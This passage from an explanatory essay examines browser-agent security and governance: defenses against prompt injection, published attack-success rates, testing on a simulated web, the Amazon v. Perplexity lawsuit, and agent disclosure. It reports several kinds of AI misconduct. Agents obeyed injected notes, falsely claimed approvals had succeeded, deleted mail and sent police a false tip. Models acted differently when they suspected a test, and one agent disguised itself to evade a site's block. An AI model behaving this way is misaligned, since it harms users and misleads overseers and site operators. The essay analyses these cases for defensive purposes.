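Other automatic checks examine the content the agent receives. While Chrome's planner works, a classifier checks every page for injected instructions and can block actions based on them. In Anthropic's auto mode, probes inspect the results of the agent's actions, including page content, before the model uses them, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. Checks on incoming content may miss an attack written like ordinary office prose, as the notes in Hossen's experiment were. Parker concedes that Chrome's classifier can't flag everything.

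### Fixed rules in the browser

A deterministic check applies its rule without interpreting the page's text, so nothing written on the page can change the result. If the rule allows only the sites of the rail company and its payment provider, the check blocks a hotel site even if the planner treats the visit as urgent. Chrome enforces its lists of permitted origins this way once it has drawn them up, although a model helps select the origins.

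Google advises developers to make agents reject any tool response above a set length, because longer untrusted text gives an attacker more room for malicious instructions. It also recommends that agents ask the user before using a website's tool, unless the site has clearly marked the tool as read-only. Google warns that a malicious site may hide instructions in its tool descriptions.

Fixed rules don't prevent harm from actions they allow. For example, an agent with access to the rail site can cancel the trip to Paris. The browser may also lack the information it needs to tell a good request from a bad one. When an agent registers a webhook, the outgoing form contains the full address, so software in the browser could compare it with the address the user named. But when the agent approves a consent request, the details of the app and account are in the service's records, and a browser that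 sees only the approval click can't check them.

### A check where the action completes

Hossen therefore puts the check at the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service gets an "authority envelope", a list of exactly what the user's task authorises. The envelope specifies the app and account for an access request, or the address for a webhook. The service rejects any request outside the envelope. A web page cannot change the envelope, because the user's side fixes it before the agent opens any page.

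In 70 attack runs with this check, the agents fell for the notes as before and submitted the request every time, some more than once. The service rejected all 103 requests. It also let the action through in all 73 runs in which the user's task had named it, so the check was not simply blocking everything.

The envelope has to be specific. In another test, the task authorised access to an archive account, but the page requested access to the main one. Haiku submitted the wrong approval in all 5 runs, and the service blocked each one. It would have accepted them if the envelope had named only the app. GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in 8 runs and reported the mismatch.

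For the train booking, the envelope might allow one adult ticket for 14 January at no more than €120. The rail company's server would then refuse a second ticket, a cancellation or a link to an outside app, even if the agent clicked the right button in a valid session. A payment mandate sets the same kind of limit, but only on the payment.

The perfect scores measure enforcement when the envelope is correct. Hossen's software could read authorisations from only two task formats, and a program that had to interpret "book me a train to the conference" would make mistakes. The service must also know that an agent is controlling the session and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't alter. The signed credentials that researchers have proposed for agents might provide such a channel, but the rail company would have to support them. The user also loses some convenience, because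 a request to "complete any pending setup tasks" doesn't authorise any particular address. The service would reject even a legitimate webhook until the user restated the task with the address in it.

Blocking the action didn't remove the attacker's influence on what the agent told its user. In 49 of 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final answer recommended that the user approve the access review as a next step. In 2 others, the agent wrongly reported that the approval had gone through. A user who follows the agent's recommendation makes the click that the service refused from the agent. The service should therefore tell the user about the refusal directly.

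### Attack rates since 2025

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agents since the first pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025. Jeffrey reported in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* that new safeguards had cut the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one case before those safeguards, a fake email from an employer led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

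Anthropic tested a later version of the extension, running on Claude Opus 4.5, with an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released.

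| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 129 scenarios, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| 129 scenarios, July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| 110 scenarios, September 2026 | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| 110 scenarios, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

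The 2026 tests used auto mode's safeguards. The last row describes the model before Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

In the table, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against the 2025 pilot, probably because the attacks had improved rather than because the model was easier to trick. Opus 5 appears twice with different rates because Anthropic changed the scenarios between July and September. Comparisons within one test are more useful. In July, for example, auto mode reduced Opus 4.8's rate from almost a third of attempts to about one in 1,300.

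Rates also depend on how often the attacker may try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks broke through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed with probability

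1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38%

and a hundred with probability 99%. The lower observed figures suggest that some situations were much harder to exploit than others. A single average hides that difference, and an attacker can concentrate on the weak ones.

How well an agent resists attacks also depends on its interface. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

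A better attacker can change the result just as much. In the September card, Gray Swan's older automated attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 without probes in 9.26% of coding attempts. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87% on the same 40 scenarios. Both attackers had practised on those scenarios, an advantage real criminals would usually lack. The browser test was easier for the newer models in this respect, because Anthropic replayed attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

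Fable 5.1's score also includes responses from other models. When one of its safety classifiers blocks a request that seems to involve hacking or dangerous biology, an earlier Claude model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. A user who has chosen the newest model may therefore be relying on an older one during an attack.

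No attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with auto mode on, but the true success rate could be above zero. If each scenario is an independent trial, an agent vulnerable in 2.7% of such scenarios would still pass all 110 about one time in twenty. The result also doesn't cover kinds of attack that were not tested, or users who have switched Claude in Chrome to "Skip all approvals".

These results don't contradict Hossen's 73 successes in 73 runs. Hossen tested undefended agents, one of them on a cheaper model, with a note that worked, while Anthropic tested its newer models with its strongest safeguards against a varied set of attacks.

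### Testing on a simulated web

An agent tested on live sites can do real damage. During one such test, Anthropic's agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a private imitation of the web that Google built for Chrome's auto browse. The imitation contains thousands of simulated websites, including social media feeds and shops with working checkouts, and every test starts from the same clean state.

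When the agent types a site's real address, software intercepts the connection before it reaches the internet and serves an imitation of the site, with a security certificate that the test browser accepts. Google uses real addresses because it found that giving the agent the address of a test server made it more likely to suspect a test and behave differently. AI agents build the imitation sites. One writes the specification, another writes the code, and others look for faults that might reveal the site is an imitation.

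In its tests, Google can plant hostile instructions at any step of a task, in visible text, in images or in the labels that screen readers use. Parker explains that security researchers write the first attacks and language models then produce variations. Google concentrates on adverts and user comments, which can reach many people, and on attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing credentials. Its engineers use the attacks' success rate to see whether a change has made Chrome safer, but Parker's post doesn't give that rate.

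Every laboratory has to deal with models that suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test would resist planted attacks better than the real ones it meets while working for a traveller.

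### Are browsing agents ready for the public?

Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", called the pilot's remaining 11.2% "catastrophic" and questioned whether anyone could build such an agent safely. In 2026, University of Washington researchers who tested seven agentic browsers advised users to avoid them for now.

After running a commercial browser agent for a year, Vardanyan (2025) concludes in *Building Browser Agents* that general-purpose autonomous browsing is fundamentally unsafe. He argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's bank, email and work systems, and he wants specialised agents whose limits are set in code. His company builds its own agent this way, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

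Providers don't claim that the problem is solved. Parker describes Chrome's layers of defense as a way to make attacks difficult and costly. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for security, and that security involves trade-offs with usability. Users are a weak safeguard, since most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a plainly dangerous command.

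The figures from 2026 have strengthened the providers' case. Opus 5 had a failure rate of zero with auto mode and 3.70% on its own. The Decoder called the zero rate a big deal, recalling OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

How much an attack success rate matters depends partly on how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose one errand in 10,000 involves a planted instruction and 1% of those attacks succeed. A traveller would face a one-in-a-million risk per errand, far below the illustrative 3% chance of an ordinary mistake with the ticket. But if 7 million users each ran one errand a day, about seven of them would be victims daily. The one-in-10,000 figure is a guess, and Google says attacks on the web are becoming more common.

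Attacks also differ from ordinary errors in that an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it until the provider responds. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it, if the attack works. Automatic updates let Google send out a fix quickly, but they don't help the people the attack reached before the fix.

Layers of defense help most when they fail independently, so that one layer usually stops an attack that another misses. The September results only partly support this independence. Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Sonnet 5's only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers therefore doesn't give a reliable combined rate. A critic that never reads the page, or a fixed rule, is more likely to fail on different attacks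 from the model it protects.

The two sides have moved closer together in practice, since Anthropic and Google have both limited what their general agents may do. Anthropic's pilot blocked financial sites by default, as Jeffrey reported, and Chrome prompts the user before opening a bank's site. Vardanyan would go further and limit how much an attacker could gain from a successful attack.

In the train example, an agent in a separate profile, signed in only to the rail site and with a virtual card limited to €120, could still cancel the trip to Paris or reveal the traveller's home address, but it couldn't empty a bank account. The attack success rates measured in 2026 look acceptable for that errand. In the traveller's everyday profile, the same agent could open the mailbox that receives password resets for most of their other accounts. A single successful attack there could cost far more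 than a train ticket, and 110 scenarios without a failure are too few to justify the risk.

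## What does the agent owe to websites and other people?

Most of the limits so far protect the user. But a browsing agent also works on other companies' websites, and it may write to people who never agreed to deal with one. Suppose the rail company's terms let the traveller buy the €118 ticket by hand but ban automated programs. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting in US courts since November 2025 over whether a user's permission to use a site also covers the user's agent.

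### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity predates Comet, Perplexity's browser. Amazon's lawyer dates it to November 2024 in a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). At the time, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop this and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms.

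Comet's agent instead used the customer's own account. Amazon noticed this in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar California statute. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technologist's essay, reproduces the main passages of the complaint. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's agent, Comet, identified itself to Amazon's servers as Google Chrome and so "covertly poses as a human customer". It also alleged that criminals could hijack Comet to steal customers' data, and that Comet spoiled the personalised shopping experience.

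Perplexity answered that the agent needed no permission beyond the customer's. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes the company's claim that a user agent "has exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only at the user's request. Perplexity also says Amazon wants Comet gone because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

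Amazon won the first round on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney issued an injunction. She found that Comet probably entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the site. The idea comes from a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site may revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with it.

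The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the June hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the user can't be the only one accessing the store, because "everything stops" if you cut the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one judge worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban.

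On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court analysed a Comet purchase:

1. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, which the assistant carries out in the browser.

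Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user accesses the store, with the assistant's help. The assistant itself couldn't violate the CFAA, because the law applies to persons and the court considered the assistant a tool, however advanced. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is both a criminal and a civil statute, and Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers criminals for letting Comet access the store.

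Where traffic comes from is a poor guide to who is responsible for it, and who chose the action seems a better test. Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer. Cutting the connection to Perplexity would then not stop the agent, and Amazon would hardly be happier. A provider could also send unrequested commands to a user's browser, and the resulting requests would still come from the user's computer.

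McCarthy explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the court decided only what "access" means in these two statutes, for this product, and left other claims open. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks how the ruling affects users and quotes a footnote in which the court says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Treating the agent as a tool protected Perplexity, but it also means the shopper may be the one who broke Amazon's rules.

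Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

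On 1 December a judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how data moved between the user, Perplexity and Amazon, so a version of the product that moves data differently could lead to a different ruling. For now, no injunction keeps Comet out of Amazon's store, and the courts have not finally decided whether Perplexity owes Amazon anything.

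### Does the right to use a site include the right to send an agent?

The Ninth Circuit's decision about who accesses a server doesn't settle what sites ought to allow. Pattison and colleagues argue that when a site blocks an authorised agent, it stops the user from exercising their own authority. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, because a hospital that refused to hear the surrogate would be overriding the patient.

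Sites can forbid customers to lend an account to a friend, which looks like a counterexample to the argument for delegation. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent would never have bought a subscription. But the company behind the agent can still benefit from the access. Kaba complains in the letter that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect shopping histories and payment methods from customers who use Comet on Amazon. The argument for delegation is much stronger if the provider may use what the agent sees only for the user's task.

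Amazon's spokesperson made a different comparison, telling Bloomberg that shopping agents should respect a seller's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines. This comparison fits "Buy with Pro", where Perplexity placed orders through its own accounts, better than it fits Comet. A delivery app is a separate business that resells access to the restaurant, while Comet acts for someone who is already Amazon's customer.

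Amazon and other sites also have more practical objections:

- Security is the most serious. An agent that a planted instruction has hijacked looks to Amazon like a customer. But ordinary browsers have security holes too, and Educated Guesswork wonders whether Amazon worries as much about their makers.
- Agents can load many more pages than people do. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that one user's question may produce 20 times the traffic of a human visit, although companies collecting training data still cause most of the automated load. A speed limit would deal with this without a ban.
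- Agents don't look at advertisements. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law already lets people use ad blockers. The objection is weak coming from Amazon, which still makes the sale, and stronger from a small news site that has only its advertising to live on.
- Amazon has spent billions of dollars on its shopping experience. Comet may miss a better price, and it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery that is already on its way. Some customers will lose out as a result, but they chose Comet.
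- Customers accept the terms of service, and Amazon's require agents to identify themselves. Educated Guesswork objects that a site could ban ad blockers in the same way, and then sue any browser maker that built one in.

Pattison and colleagues would let a site restrict agents if doing so actually serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work, and the costs don't outweigh the benefits. The rail company could limit how many searches an agent runs per minute, but it could not exclude agents on the grounds that they never buy travel insurance. A support group that wants only human members could probably keep agents out altogether.

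### An economic case for a conditional right

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a limited right for users to authorise an automated agent to do what their account already permits. The user can revoke this authority at any time, and the agent acts as the user's representative without becoming a new account holder. The right doesn't cover scraping, defeating human-verification tests or overriding access controls.

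The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform, and each invests before knowing how the others will behave. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the platform builds things like fraud detection. They then bargain over the value this creates. Each party's share is its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

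If a website can veto an agent, the provider may have no reason to build it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent that works well on a rail site is worth €12 per customer, and its provider must first spend €4.50 per customer adapting it. If the rail company can veto the agent, nobody gets anything until the customer, the provider and the rail company all cooperate, so each receives a third, or €4. The provider would lose €0.50 per customer, so it doesn't build the agent.

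Now give the user a right to delegate, and suppose that the user and provider can create €6 of value even if the rail company doesn't cooperate. Across the six possible orders, the provider adds €12 twice, €6 once and nothing three times:

(12 + 12 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = €5

The provider now earns €0.50 and builds the agent. The user also gets €5, but the rail company's share falls from €4 to €2, so it has less reason to invest in fraud detection. Amazon's point about investment therefore holds in the model, although the same reasoning applies to everyone else's investment.

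A right to delegate has a second drawback. If a badly made agent leaks other customers' data or overloads the site, the agent's provider bears only part of the damage, so it will spend too little on prevention. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation". An agent would have to show that its user explicitly authorised it and can revoke that authority. It would also have to keep auditable records, respect rate limits, collect little data and reduce security risks. The site couldn't refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could still exclude uncertified ones.

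In the paper's simulations, this arrangement does better than full control by either side. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters for illustration and don't present them as estimates of any real dispute. If Amazon's account is accurate, Comet would have failed certification in August 2025, because it hid the agent's activity and evaded a block. But Amazon would have had to admit a compliant version. Much would depend on who runs the certification. A large platform could lobby for requirements that its own agent meets easily and a small open-source project can't afford to meet.

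### Should an agent identify itself to websites?

Browsers send each site a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

A user-agent string is also easy to fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposed open standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. The provider keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Its agent signs each request with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce the signature. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, signed its requests this way.

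Signing is easiest for a cloud browser, because the provider's servers send the requests. An extension in the traveller's Chrome would need access to a key on the traveller's computer, where someone might copy it. A signature shows whose agent is visiting, but not what the traveller has allowed it to do.

The case against identification is that sites would use it to discriminate against agents, as they have against browsers. Chrome's user-agent string mentions Mozilla and Safari because sites used to check for those names before offering certain features. Vivaldi and Brave, two browsers built on Chrome's open-source code, often send Chrome's string for similar reasons. Comet's disguise was fairly ordinary for a browser, though it also hid an agent. Perplexity had good reason to expect a block, since Amazon had told it before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorised in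 the store. Other sites might discriminate less openly, by letting the agent in but showing it only the expensive fares.

Pattison and colleagues propose that agents identify themselves and that sites be required to disclose what they let agents do, what they block and why. The US Federal Trade Commission could perhaps already treat secret blocking as deceptive if a site advertises full access. Where people may browse anonymously, an agent could show that somebody authorised it without revealing who.

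There seems to be a good case for agents identifying themselves on logged-in sites, even before sites accept their half of the bargain. The rail company already knows who the traveller is, so the agent gives away little of the traveller's privacy by declaring itself. If the company then blocks it, the traveller at least knows why the booking failed and can complain or go elsewhere. The case is weaker when the agent compares fares without logging in, because it poses little risk to anybody's account and the company has more to gain from treating it badly.

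### Refusals, human checks and the site's own tools

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Amazon accused Muse of not identifying itself and of apparently storing customers' credentials. Meta had already said the agent can't see passwords.

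An agent that meets such a notice should stop and tell its user. In Cloudflare's tests, ChatGPT stopped when it reached a block page and sent no further requests under another name. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it has an interest in praising this behaviour, but evading a block can also harm the user. Pattison and colleagues mention that the head of product at X threatened to ban people who experimented with automated access. If the rail company banned people for this, the traveller could lose the account that holds next month's trip to Paris.

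Obeying every refusal could give sites too much power, which is a reason for regulators and courts to limit what sites can refuse. Amazon, for example, has its own shopping agent and would benefit from keeping rivals out. If every agent obeys, an unfair refusal may never face a challenge. But an agent in the middle of a booking should still obey, because it can't tell whether a block protects against fraud or competition, and ignoring the block would risk its user's account.

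Human-verification tests, or captchas, are refusals that a user can often resolve. The agent can hand over the browser and let the traveller complete the test. This is honest if the test is only meant to confirm that a real customer is behind the request. If the site's terms ban agents altogether, returning control to the agent after the test would mislead the site's operator, so the traveller should finish the booking by hand. This annoys people who have already logged in and paid for an agent to spare them such chores. Operators could help by stating whether they ban agents or only require a real customer behind the request.

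Sites that welcome agents can use WebMCP to offer them named tools, so that an agent can request trains by date instead of clicking through a calendar. The site handles fewer page loads and gets a clear request, and the agent is less likely to press the wrong button. A site can also withhold a step from agents, as Shopify does by leaving the purchase itself out of its checkout tool.

A fair rule is that the agent uses a site's tool if it does what the user asked, and otherwise uses the ordinary page as the user could. Requiring the agent to use these tools whenever they exist would go too far, because the site decides what they can do. A rail company might offer a tool for buying tickets but none for claiming refunds, or list its most expensive fares first. Amazon already restricts what affiliates, businesses that earn commission by sending it customers, can build with its programming interface.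 Educated Guesswork notes that the interface's terms forbid apps that "emulate Amazon's own shopping app functionality".

### Telling people that they are dealing with software

A rail company's customer service staff might care whether a person wrote the message they receive, though it makes no difference to the company's server. A private buyer might care too, like the man who thought he was writing to the seller of a keyboard when Muse was answering.

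Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This seems to cover an agent that chats with a buyer or a customer service employee. The duty falls on the provider, so the user doesn't have to remember it. It is less clear whether an agent interacts "directly" with someone who reads a web form the agent submitted a day earlier.

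American state laws leave more gaps. California's bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale or influence their vote. It applies to accounts whose activity is all or nearly all automated, so an agent that sometimes answers from a person's ordinary account may fall outside it. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. That law wasn't aimed at private sellers, or at travellers whose agents complain to rail companies. Most of these rules are written for businesses that use AI to deal with consumers.

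Labeling every message that software helps produce has drawbacks. People already send messages that software has corrected or translated, and labels on all of them would soon become meaningless. A buyer who knows they are negotiating with an agent might try to manipulate it, for example by hiding an instruction in an offer. A person who uses an agent because of a disability may not want to announce it to every shop.

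A workable rule is to base disclosure on whether the user has read the message. If the traveller approves a complaint before the agent sends it, the complaint is the traveller's, even if the agent drafted it. If the agent writes and sends messages by itself, it should say so in the first one and answer truthfully whenever someone asks. "I'm an automated assistant replying for the seller" would have given the keyboard's buyer a reason to confirm the pickup before driving for half an hour.

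Booking forms don't need a label saying that an AI filled them in, because the rail company's software processes them and the passenger's details are the same whoever types them. Forms that ask for testimony do need one, though it can't make the testimony true. If the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police had identified itself as AI, detectives could have discarded the tip sooner, but the model would still have reported a sighting that never happened.
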